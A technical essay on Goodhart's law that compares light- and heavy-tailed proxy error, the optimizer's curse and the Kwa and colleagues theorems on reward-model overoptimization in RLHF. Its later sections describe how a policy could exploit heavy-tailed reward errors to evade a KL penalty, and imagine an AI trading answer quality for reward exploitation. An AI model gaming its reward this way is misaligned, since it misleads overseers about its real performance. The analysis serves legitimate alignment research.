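# When Does Optimizing an Imperfect Proxy Do Only Limited Damage to the True Goal?

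## What counts as a mild failure of a proxy, and what counts as a catastrophic one?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to lose its link with what it stands for once people use it to guide decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with this wording in 1996 and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it a year later.

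Social scientists and economists had reached similar ideas by then. Campbell's law is that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it. The Lucas critique, from macroeconomics, is that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think Campbell arguably has the better claim to priority.

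None of these formulations specifies how much harm follows. A measure can become less informative and still leave its users much better off than when they started, or it can leave them worse off. Using one name for both cases causes a lot of confusion.

### The goal, the proxy and the error

Let V stand for the true goal, a number attached to each possible outcome that is higher when the outcome is better. Let U stand for the proxy, the score that someone optimizes because V is unknown or too expensive to measure. The error X is the difference between them, so that

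U = V + X.

Suppose a basketball coach wants players who will score well over a whole season but can judge them only by one afternoon of trials. A player who averages 8 points a game gets lucky and scores 12. The player's true value V is 8 and the error X is 4, but the coach sees only the 12. If the coach ignored the trial and picked players at random, the team's expected ability would be the average of everyone who tried out. That average is the baseline, the true value obtained with no optimization.

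The equation itself involves no assumptions, because X is defined as whatever is left over. Assumptions enter when someone makes a claim about X, for instance that a player's luck is independent of ability, or that enormous strokes of luck are very rare. Thomas and Kwa use this set-up in their 2023 forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, but grant that X may be artificial and that the world may be better described as pairs of U and V. They treat X separately anyway, as is usual in the theory, because this allows exact answers.

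### Three models of optimization

A policy is a rule that produces outcomes with certain probabilities. Optimizing a proxy means moving from a starting policy to a new one that produces high-scoring outcomes more often. Researchers usually measure the distance between the two policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy makes an outcome, averaged over the outcomes that the new policy produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero nats means that the policy hasn't changed.

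In the simplest model, we keep only the outcomes whose proxy score U is at least some threshold t. We then measure E[V | U ≥ t], the average true value V of the outcomes kept. Raising t increases the optimization pressure. As OpenAI explains in a post on measuring Goodhart's law, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the fraction of outcomes kept. A coach who keeps the top 1% of trialists has applied 4.6 nats of optimization pressure.

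In best-of-n sampling, the optimizer draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It is a practical method as well as a model: OpenAI reports that WebGPT, its web-browsing question-answering system, did better when it picked the best of 64 answers than after reinforcement learning. The KL divergence has a neat form:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let u, between 0 and 1, be the share of possible answers that a given answer beats on proxy score. Before selection, every u is equally likely, so its density is 1. The winner among n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first, taken over winners, is log n minus (n − 1)/n. The number of draws needed grows roughly exponentially with this average, which is about 0.6 nats for n = 4, about 5.9 for n = 1,000, and 10 for n of roughly 60,000.

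Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model can give just two answers, each half the time, sampling can never move it more than log 2 (about 0.7 nats) from its starting distribution, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is a good approximation when every answer is so improbable that the n draws almost never contain a repeat, which is often true of long answers from a language model.

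The third model is the one closest to how developers train language models. The optimizer looks for the policy that maximizes

E[U] − β · KL,

the average proxy score minus a charge for every nat of distance from the starting policy. Its exact solution, which Beirami and colleagues restate, multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(U/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A large β keeps the policy close to home, and as β shrinks the highest-scoring outputs take over.

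These models are simpler than real training. Thomas and Kwa point out that the learning algorithm has biases of its own, so training a system on a score need not give the same result as filtering its outputs by that score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to get the same effect, whether good or bad, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods.

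### When the proxy is a learned model

In much of AI training, U is the output of another neural network. Developers want helpful or accurate answers, but only careful human checking can establish whether they have them. So they collect human judgments about which of two answers is better and train a model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts a pretrained language model to score highly with the reward model, usually with a KL penalty of the kind above. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe the penalty's main purpose as limiting the consequences of the reward model's mistakes. If the language model stays near its starting point, it should keep producing the sort of text on which the reward model is reliable.

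Measuring how U and V diverge requires measuring V, and collecting enough human labels to do that costs too much. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of humans. They treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward, and trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies. They looked for what they call overoptimization, in which further optimizing the proxy starts to lower the gold score. OpenAI concedes that real human preferences can also miss what people care about, and such experiments don't measure that second gap.

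### Four kinds of failure

In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Garrabrant proposed that proxies fail in at least four ways, and Manheim and Garrabrant later gave each a simple formal model. Garrabrant's original examples come from basketball, mostly with height as the proxy for ability.

Regressional failure happens because selecting for a high proxy score U selects partly for high noise X, so the winners have less of the true goal V than their scores suggest. Height helps in basketball, but the best player of the day was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer would probably not match him. Extremal failure happens when very high scores occur under conditions unlike those in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

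Causal failure happens when someone acts on a proxy that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. In Garrabrant's example, height is the goal instead of the proxy, and someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball. Adversarial failure requires a second party with different aims, who learns what the proxy is and arranges to score well on it. For example, when height is the proxy for basketball ability, aspiring professionals may lie about their height.

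Causal failure, unlike the other three, disappears if one only selects cases that already have a high score instead of intervening to raise the score. This matters for the models above because threshold filtering and best-of-n sampling, taken by themselves, only select.

Garrabrant calls the regressional kind "by far the most benign" and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not identical. Someone who faces only this kind should still choose the option with the highest proxy score. However, the four kinds are classified by mechanism, not by severity. For example, Manheim and Garrabrant describe a causal case in which a regulator sets a variable that lies between the goal and the metric. The metric goes up and no longer tracks the goal, but the goal itself may not change.

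### Rival meanings of "catastrophic"

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the proxy score grows without limit while the true value ends up no better than if nobody had optimized. They show that this can happen when very large errors are common enough. Thomas and Kwa had introduced the term in the 2023 post, and a reader on the forum objected that ending where you started is not very bad. An AI company could even take the theorem as reassurance that the worst case does no harm, and press ahead.

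One author replied that "catastrophic" was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for when a network loses one skill while learning another. Such a network does no worse at the old task than an untrained one. Similarly, if the error is independent of the goal, selecting for a high U never brings the average true value V below the baseline, so a return to baseline is the worst possible result in this model. The baseline can still be bad. If RLHF adds nothing, a company is left with a raw language model it did not want to ship. For a superintelligent system, the author suggested, the baseline might amount to putting the world irreversibly into a random state.

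The reader was right about the word, and I think most people outside machine learning would agree. The reply was also right that how much is at stake depends on the baseline.

Majka and El-Mhamdi classify outcomes by what happens to V as the threshold on U rises toward its limit. There is no Goodhart effect if U and V stay positively correlated among the cases above the threshold and V rises to its maximum. The effect is benign if the correlation fades to zero but V still rises to its maximum, weak if the average V stays below its maximum, and strong if V falls to its minimum. A return to baseline therefore counts as "weak" here, although Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic. A "strong" effect need not be a disaster either. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, V averages 1 before selection and cannot go below 0, so the total loss is one unit.

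El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had earlier used "strong" to mean a negative correlation between U and V among the top scorers. That correlation can be negative even when the top scorers still have a higher V than average. Suppose the coach's trialists average 5 points, the top tenth 9 and the top hundredth 7. Choosing the top hundredth is then worse than choosing the top tenth, but still better than drawing from the hat. El-Mhamdi and Hoang reserve "catastrophic" for a third case, which they also call infinite, where V tends to minus infinity. They show that this is possible even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of V, provided that extreme errors are most common where V is worst.

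People who argue about AI risk generally mean something of this last kind. In Garrabrant's closing example, a person whose complicated goal includes going to Mars searches for a plan and receives one that involves building a superintelligence. The plan "gets you to Mars, but also kills you".

Four grades of outcome keep these meanings apart.

| Grade | Where the true value ends up | Labels that can cover it |
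|---|---|---|
| Reduced gain | Above the baseline, but short of what the proxy score promised | "Benign" and many "weak" cases in Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Return to baseline | Where it would have been with no optimization | "Catastrophic" in Kwa and colleagues; "weak" in Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Loss below baseline | Lower than with no optimization, though people can recover | "Strong" in Majka and El-Mhamdi |
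| Ruin | So low, or so hard to reverse, that no earlier gain makes up for it | "Infinite" in El-Mhamdi and Hoang; "catastrophe" in arguments about AI risk |

Only the first of these is mild. The first three describe averages, which mean little without a stated baseline and amount of optimization pressure, because the same proxy can produce a reduced gain at 2 nats and a loss at 10. Ruin is different because it only has to happen once, and there is no second attempt. A policy with a good average may still carry a small chance of ruin.

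## How much is lost when the proxy is the goal plus independent noise?

The simplest error a proxy can have is noise independent of the goal, which causes regressional failure. Manheim and Garrabrant model this noise as normally distributed (following a bell curve). If the goal is also normally distributed, we can calculate how much of the goal is lost because of the noise.

### How a high score divides between value and luck

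Suppose V and X are independent and normal. V has mean μ and variance σ_V², and X has mean zero and variance σ_X². We observe a score u and want the average true value of outcomes with that score. By Bayes's rule, the probability that V equals v is proportional to how common v is, times how common the necessary error u − v is:

p(v | u) ∝ exp(−(v − μ)²/2σ_V²) · exp(−(u − v)²/2σ_X²).

The first factor pulls the estimate towards the mean μ and the second pulls it towards the score u. Their product is another normal curve, and its peak, which is also its average, lies where the two pulls balance:

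(v − μ)/σ_V² = (u − v)/σ_X².

Solving for v gives

E[V | U = u] = μ + (u − μ) · σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²).

On average, the part of a score above the mean splits between goal and noise in proportion to their variances. Suppose the basketball trialists' true abilities average 4 points a game with a standard deviation of 2, and luck on the day also has a standard deviation of 2. A player who scores 12 is 8 points above average. On average, half of that excess is ability, so the coach should expect the player to average 8 points a game. If luck's standard deviation were three times that of ability, only a tenth of the excess would be ability, and the coach should expect 4.8.

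Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also becomes accurate for noise of other shapes, provided V is normal and the noise stays within a narrow enough band. In either case, the average true value rises linearly with the proxy score, which is why they can use the formula to test what kind of error real reward models have.

### What best-of-n sampling delivers

The correlation between U and V in this model is

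ρ = σ_V/√(σ_V² + σ_X²),

and its square is the variance ratio above. If we measure the proxy and the goal each in its own standard deviations, an outcome that scores z above average on the proxy is on average ρz above average on the goal.

The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, and the largest of 1,000 averages 3.24. When V has variance 1, these are the average gains in V from selecting with a perfect proxy. An imperfect proxy gives ρ times as much, for any n. ρ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, when the noise has the same variance as the goal, and about 0.32 when the noise has nine times the variance.

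| Noise variance | ρ | n | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | With a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 16 | 5.58 | 0.56 | 1.77 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 1,000 | 10.25 | 1.03 | 3.24 |

The noisier proxy is a poor guide, but choosing by it is still better than choosing at random. The noise mainly increases the number of draws needed to get an equally good result. With a proxy at ρ = 0.32, a thousand draws do about as well as four draws with a perfect proxy. At ρ = 0.71, a hundred draws do about as well as sixteen with a perfect proxy.

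The KL-penalized optimizer from the previous section loses the same fraction. Its weighting factor e^(U/β) is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the two factors act separately, and V ends up with the distribution it would have had if the developer had rewarded V itself with the same β. But the policy also moves towards outputs with large X, which uses up KL divergence. With normal distributions, only a share ρ² of the nats goes into raising V, so at ρ = 0.32 about nine-tenths of them go into raising X. For a fixed number of nats, the gain in V is again ρ times what a perfect proxy would give.

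### The optimizer's curse

The winners in the table are better than average but much worse than their scores. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same gap in decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several options and a client takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many attempts, the client should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate.

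In the simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a client who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

The effect doesn't require normal errors or equally good options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. So the chosen option's overestimate averages zero or more.

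Disappointment shrinks slowly as the options become easier to tell apart. If the three true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the client picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper gave much smaller disappointments, 0.22 and 0.05, which Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction attributed to a mistake in the simulation.

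Errors that the options share do less damage. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the client will choose an option with a high estimate. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the client is not disappointed on average. A company is in roughly this position when it compares several ways to develop one oil field using a single estimate of how much oil is there. An error in that estimate shifts the estimated value of every option together, so it can't favour any of them.

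In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse lies in believing the estimated value of the chosen option, not in making a bad decision. The client may well be choosing the best available option. Gelman agrees with a reader that the winner's curse in auctions has a similar structure, since the lowest bidder for a contracting job has probably underestimated the cost.

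Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates as noisy evidence. The client starts with a prior distribution (a view of how good such options tend to be, formed before seeing the estimates) and uses Bayes's rule to combine it with each estimate. For normal distributions, this gives the variance-ratio formula again. In the first row of the table, it halves the winner's score from 2.50 to 1.25, which equals the winner's average true value.

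This works because the client, when choosing, knows the estimates but not the true values. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, whereas the corrected figure is the average true value given the estimates. Picking the highest corrected figure uses no information beyond those estimates, so it introduces no new bias.

The weak point is the prior. Ben-Haim reasonably asks where the probability distributions should come from. A coach who overestimates how much ability varies will shrink the trial scores too little, and some of the disappointment will remain.

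If every option has the same prior and equally noisy estimates, shrinking the estimates toward the prior lowers expectations for the top option without changing the ranking. With unequal noise, shrinking can change the choice. A reader of a forum post on Smith and Winkler's paper, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labeled 50, which is almost exact. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die and range from 36 to 60. The box labeled 60 looks best, though it holds fewer coins than the first.

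Garrabrant's advice to choose the highest proxy score when only regressional failure is at work can therefore fail if some scores are noisier than others. If the goal has mean 0 and variance 1, the average goal value is 0.4 for a score of 4 with noise variance 9, but 0.5 for a score of 1 with noise variance 1.

### Why the top scorer is seldom the best

The best basketball players are not the tallest. *Why the tails come apart* (2014), a widely read forum essay, argues that with almost any imperfect correlation, the cases that rank highest on one variable are not the ones that rank highest on the other. One explanation is that too much of a helpful trait does harm, for example because very tall players lack agility. The essay accepts that such trade-offs are probably common, but it offers a more general explanation that doesn't depend on them.

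Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. If a population has 10 people who are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, it will have about 500 who are three above. About one person in 44 is more than two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, so we would expect about 11 such people among the 500 and none among the 10. Those 11 people's scores on the two traits add up to at least five standard deviations, compared with about four for a typical member of the smaller group. The richest person will probably come from the larger group, even though the smaller group is richer on average.

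In this example the proxy is missing something that matters, whereas in the coach's trial it contains luck that doesn't matter. For normal variables measured in standard deviations the result is the same. A correlation of 0.5 means that someone four standard deviations up on the proxy is on average two up on the goal. (The essay calls this 0.5 the R-squared, but it is the correlation, and it accounts for only a quarter of the variance.)

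With two candidates, the one with the higher score is the better one 75% of the time when ρ is 0.71 and 60% of the time when ρ is 0.32. As more candidates enter, the chance that the top scorer is truly the best falls towards zero, but the top scorer's average true value keeps rising. According to the essay, the top scorer is still the best bet, since nobody knows which of the lower-ranked candidates is actually the best.

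### Which assumptions keep the cost limited

In the normal model, more selection always brings more true value, so the result is never worse than the baseline. The gap between the selected option's proxy score and its true value grows without limit, but it remains a fixed fraction of the proxy score. With ρ at 0.32, the gap increases from 5.0 to 9.2 as n goes from 16 to 1,000.

Independence alone is enough to keep the true value from ending below the baseline. An outcome with true value v passes a threshold t if its error is at least t − v. Better outcomes can pass with smaller errors, and the error has the same distribution for every outcome, so a threshold always keeps at least as large a share of the good outcomes as of the bad ones. This argument fails without independence. If the largest errors occur among the worst outcomes, selecting harder can push the true value below the baseline.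 Kwa and colleagues warn that assumptions about the error that seem sufficient for a good result often aren't.

Continued growth in V needs light-tailed error as well. A very high score might come entirely from error, or from slightly less error and slightly more value. If the tail of the error X thins out faster than exponentially, the second explanation becomes ever more likely relative to the first as the score rises, so V accounts for more and more of the score. This is the intuition behind Kwa and colleagues' result that, with independent, light-tailed error, the true value becomes arbitrarily high as the developer relaxes the KL penalty. Exponential tails are a borderline case under threshold selection. If V is normal with variance 1 and the error has variance 1 and exponential tails on both sides, the average V levels off at about 1.41 as the threshold rises. With heavy-tailed error,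 the true value can fall back to the baseline.

True value can increase without limit only if the goal has no maximum. An answer to a factual question, for example, can't be better than completely correct. If V has a maximum and the error is independent with a tail thinner than exponential, V rises to its maximum and stays there while the proxy score keeps rising. The straight-line formula then fails, because past a certain point every extra unit of score is noise.

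Even if the error is independent and light-tailed, the average V may not always rise with the score. It does if the logarithm of the error's density never curves upward, as with a single normal distribution, but a mixture can break this condition. Suppose V has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1 for half the candidates and 9 for the other half, with no way to tell them apart. The average V climbs to about 0.64 at a score of 2.6, falls to about 0.52 at a score of 4.5, and then rises again without limit. A candidate who scores 2.6 is therefore a better choice on average than one who scores 4.5. The higher scorer almost certainly comes from the noisier half, where V averages only a tenth of the score.

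## What changes when very large errors are not rare?

When luck is normally distributed, the highest score at the coach's trials usually belongs to a good player who had a good day. Suppose a spreadsheet error also adds a player's phone number to the score once in every few thousand entries. The scores are still accurate for almost everyone, but with enough players, the highest score will include a phone number. If the errors happen at random, the player with that score is on average no better than anyone else, and raising the cutoff further only selects for larger phone numbers.

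These slips are independent of ability, like the noise in the previous section, but their probability falls more slowly as they get larger.

### Light, heavy and subexponential tails

The tail of an error X is the chance P(X > t) that it exceeds t, for large t. X is light-tailed if this chance falls at least as fast as some exponential curve e^(−ct) with c > 0, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than every such curve. The difference shows in how often an error larger than t is also larger than t + 1.

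| Distribution of the error | P(X > t) for large t | Chance of passing 5, having passed 4 | Chance of passing 101, having passed 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | roughly e^(−t²/2) | 0.9% | effectively zero |
| Exponential, mean 1 | e^(−t) | 37% | 37% |
| Lognormal (its logarithm is standard normal) | roughly e^(−(log t)²/2) | 65% | 95% |
| Pareto, a power law | t^(−3) | 51% | 97% |

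Suppose an error is known to exceed some threshold. If the error is normal, the chance that it exceeds the threshold by at least one unit falls as the threshold rises. The exponential is the borderline case, and with a mean of 1 the chance is 37% at every threshold. For the lognormal and the Pareto, the chance approaches 100% as the threshold rises.

The main theorem about thresholds needs a slightly stronger property than a heavy tail. X is subexponential if, for two independent errors X₁ and X₂ with the same distribution as X,

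P(X₁ + X₂ > t) / P(X > t) → 2 as t grows.

For large t, 2·P(X > t) is approximately the chance that at least one of the two errors exceeds t. So the definition means that when the sum is very large, it is almost always because one of the errors is very large. With the Pareto tail in the table, the chance that one of two errors exceeds 100 is about 2 in a million, while the chance that both exceed 50 is about 6 in 100 billion. By contrast, if two standard normal errors add up to more than 10, both are almost certainly close to 5.

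Lognormal and Pareto errors are subexponential, as are errors with tails like e^(−t^a) for any a between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues note that some heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential, but that constructing one takes some work.

### One huge error or two moderate contributions

A high proxy score U = V + X can come from a large goal value V, a large error X, or some of each. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa explain the outcome by comparing how likely these cases are. If both tails are thinner than exponential, V and X most likely both contribute to the high score, as in the previous section. If both are heavier than exponential, such a combination is unlikely, and the score consists almost entirely of V or almost entirely of X, depending on which has the heavier tail.

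For example, suppose V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error X has the Pareto tail t^(−3) for all t above 1. The table compares this error with a normal error of the same variance, 0.75. The correlation between U and V is 0.76 in both cases.

| Threshold on U (Pareto error) | Share of candidates kept | Average V, Pareto error | Average V, normal error, same share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
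| 3 | 9.5% | 1.28 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.77 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.31 | 2.53 |
| 100 | one in a million | 0.03 | 3.74 |

Keeping the best tenth by proxy score gives nearly the same result with either error, so someone who measured the proxy's correlation with the goal and then selected mildly would see no sign of a problem. Under harder selection, the average V keeps rising with normal error, but with Pareto error it peaks at a threshold of about 3 and then falls back to the baseline of 0, while the proxy score keeps rising.

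Kwa and colleagues prove that this return to baseline happens whenever three conditions hold and the error is independent of the goal. V must have a finite mean, X must be subexponential, and X must have a sufficiently heavier tail than V. "Sufficiently" means that for some power p greater than 1,

t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V], the baseline.

The proof compares how easily different candidates pass. Relative to a candidate with V = 0, one with true value v passes w(v) times as often, where

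w(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

If w(v) were 1 for everyone, the threshold would keep a random sample and the average V would equal the baseline. In the Pareto example with t = 10, a candidate with V = 2 passes 1.95 times as often as one with V = 0, and a candidate with V = −2 passes 0.58 times as often. At t = 100 the figures are 1.06 and 0.94, because the tail is so flat there that two points of real ability hardly change the chance of passing.

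That covers ordinary values of V, and the rest of the proof shows that unusual ones can't change the average much. Candidates with very low V are rare and pass less often than others. Candidates with moderately high V still need a moderately large X to pass, and when errors are subexponential, that combination is much rarer than one huge X. Few candidates have a V high enough to pass with almost no help from X, but each adds at least roughly t to the total, so V's tail has to be thinner than X's by more than a factor of t.

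### Why a thin-tailed error leaves room for the goal

Kwa and colleagues get the opposite result when P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞, which holds for a normal error. If V is also independent of X, has a finite mean and has no upper limit, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit as t increases, whatever kind of tail V has.

For any level c, candidates with V below c need an error greater than t − c to pass, while candidates with V above c + 1 need only an error greater than t − c − 1. By assumption, the chance of the larger error becomes negligible relative to the chance of the smaller one as t rises, so the lower group becomes negligible relative to the upper group among candidates who pass. Since c can be as high as we like, the average V of those who pass eventually exceeds any level.

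Exponential error fails this condition because the ratio never falls below a fixed number. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out the case where the goal V is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the threshold is high enough, raising it further does not change the average V, because the amount by which an exponential error exceeds a given level has the same distribution at every level. The average V levels off at 0.90 if the error averages 0.1 and at 0.58 if the error averages 1, compared with 0.5 without selection.

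### Bounded goals with power-law errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also combine the evenly spread goal with a power-law error, and find that the correlation between U and V becomes negative among the top scorers. Candidates with a low V need a larger error to pass a high threshold, and power-law errors tend to overshoot in proportion to their size. If the error's tail is t^(−2.5), an error that passes t exceeds it by two-thirds of t on average. So with a threshold of 3, passing candidates with V = 0 score 5 on average, while those with V = 1 score about 4.3. Worthless candidates therefore make up a larger share of the highest scorers than of the other candidates who pass.

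Suppose we scale this error so that the overall correlation is 0.9. Average V peaks at about 0.90 when we keep the top 10% of candidates. It falls to 0.77 for the top 1% and 0.63 for the top 0.1%, and approaches 0.5 as selection becomes stricter. This is a "strong" effect in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, but on the four-grade scale used here it ranges only from a reduced gain to a return to baseline.

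They also draw a rule of thumb from this setting, which is to stop selecting at a fraction of roughly √(ρ^(−2) − 1). For a correlation ρ of 0.9, that means keeping at least the top 49%. The rule is too cautious here, since the peak is near the top 10%. It is more useful as a warning that ordinary selection can easily reach the stopping point even when the correlation looks excellent.

With lognormal error, their numerical calculations produced a curve in which V rises, falls and then rises again to a higher level. They could not prove that V behaves this way, and they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Any second rise must eventually end, because lognormal error is subexponential and a bounded goal meets the other conditions of the return-to-baseline theorem.

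### When the goal is heavy-tailed too

For some goals, true value is heavy-tailed too. A few investments or research ideas may be worth far more than all the rest, and in such cases a very high score might reflect real value.

If V's tail is heavier than X's by more than a factor of t, the theorem applies with the roles exchanged. As the selection threshold rises, the selected options have larger values of V, and their average error approaches the overall average. For example, if P(V > t) is t^(−2) and P(X > t) is t^(−3.5), only about one in a million of the options that score above 10,000 does so mainly because of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between U and V approaches 1 when the goal has the heavier power-law tail.

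If the error has the heavier tail, the paper states that the correlation among top scorers becomes negative. But the constant in its formula has the claimed sign only if the two power-law exponents differ by more than 1, which corresponds to the factor of t that the threshold theorem requires. With a smaller gap, the average V of the winners can keep growing as the threshold rises. For example, suppose P(V > t) is t^(−3) and P(X > t) is t^(−2.5). At a threshold of 10,000, about 99% of winners are ordinary candidates with huge errors. The other 1% have an average V of about 15,000, which raises the average for all winners to about 150, compared with a baseline of 1.5.

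Whether this counts as success depends on how many choices one can make. An investor with a thousand positions would be very pleased, but someone who can pick only one plan will almost certainly end up with an ordinary one that looked excellent.

The decline can also start very late. In one simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the goal's tail is t^(−6) and the error's is t^(−2.5), so the error's tail is much heavier. V still rises until the selection keeps only about one candidate in four million. A limit theorem describes V's eventual behavior, but optimization in practice may never be strong enough to reach it.

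Thomas and Kwa apply the threshold results to a proposal to use AI to produce AI safety research. In their simplified version, we draw random documents and keep those that human judges rate highly. V is the document's real quality and X is the judges' error. If quality is light-tailed, the errors must not be heavy-tailed, and if quality is heavy-tailed, the errors must not be much heavier-tailed. Since nobody knows which case holds, they advise making the errors light-tailed. They add that quality and error are unlikely to be independent here.

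Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously* and conclude that strong Goodhart is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimization, so developers need to limit how far they optimize. They argue that developers can't write down the true goal and therefore can't know how likely very large errors are, and that the error can grow along every dimension the proxy leaves out. They acknowledge that the underlying theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

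I think the argument justifies caution but not the word "default", since not knowing how heavy a tail is gives no evidence that it is heavy. The further claim that avoiding strong Goodhart requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal is too demanding. A goal with a maximum has no tail, yet with independent normal error its expected value still rises to that maximum as the proxy is optimized harder.

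### How a heavy tail gets around a KL penalty

Language model developers usually use a KL penalty instead of a threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that with a heavy-tailed reward, this penalty can be close to zero even when the reward is enormous.

Take a Pareto error with P(X > t) = t^(−3) again. We build a new distribution by moving a little probability into the far tail, so that the chance of exceeding t becomes 10/t. Otherwise we leave the proportions alone, both above and below t. Every error in the boosted region is larger than t, so the average error rises by at least 10. The KL cost is at most

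(10/t) · log[(10/t) / t^(−3)].

| t | Chance of exceeding t before | Chance of exceeding t after | Rise in average error | KL cost, at most | Most a standard normal error could rise at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | at least 10 | 0.16 nats | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 10,000 | at least 10 | 0.0025 nats | 0.07 |

As t grows, the rise stays at 10 or more while the cost shrinks towards zero. With 1,000/t in place of 10/t, the rise would be at least 1,000 and the cost would still shrink towards zero.

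This works because raising a rare event's probability to p requires a KL divergence of only about p times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rises. For a power law, that logarithm grows like log t, while the reward for each such event grows like t. Under an exponential tail, both grow in proportion to t, so looking further out brings no advantage. Under a normal tail, the logarithm grows like t², so looking further out gives a smaller gain for the same KL divergence. The largest gain then comes from shifting the whole bell curve. Shifting a standard normal by δ requires δ²/2 nats, which gives the last column of the table. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if a quantity is light-tailed, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded rise in its average, and the rise vanishes as the divergence does.

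If V has a light upper tail, a policy with nearly zero KL divergence from the baseline has an average V at most slightly above the baseline's, however high its proxy score is. These results don't need V and X to be independent. A small KL divergence limits how far the average V can fall only if V's lower tail is also light. If the lower tail is heavy, applying the theorem to −V shows that a policy can make the average V as low as one likes while keeping KL divergence near zero.

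Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where adding a word (strictly, a token) to a text has a predictable effect and the reward depends only on the finished text. We can therefore choose any distribution over finished texts and find next-token probabilities that reproduce it. The KL divergence per token is no more than the KL divergence for the whole text, so the loophole exists for language models too.

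### Would training find these policies?

The KL theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that a training algorithm will reach one. With a heavy-tailed reward, the usual objective E[U] − β·KL has no maximum for any value of β, because some policies score arbitrarily high with almost no KL penalty. Those policies are only one family of high scorers, though. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence both grow during training, in which case V might grow too.

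They are less hopeful about training with a fixed KL budget, which developers often use. They imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how large an error it exploits. When the reward is already high, exploiting a larger error raises the score a lot. To stay within the budget, the AI must then either lower its quality or exploit errors less often, and lowering quality reduces the score much less. This is a plausibility argument, not a proof.

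Their experiments show that ordinary optimization can run into the problem when researchers build heavy-tailed error into the proxy. In a synthetic test of best-of-n sampling, they gave the goal a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1, so the proxy was well correlated with the goal. They increased n from 1 to 65,536. With normal error, V rose throughout. With lognormal error or Student-t error, which has power-law tails, V rose at first and then, in five of six combinations, began to fall when n was around 100 to 1,000. With error from the Lévy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, V never rose significantly above the baseline.

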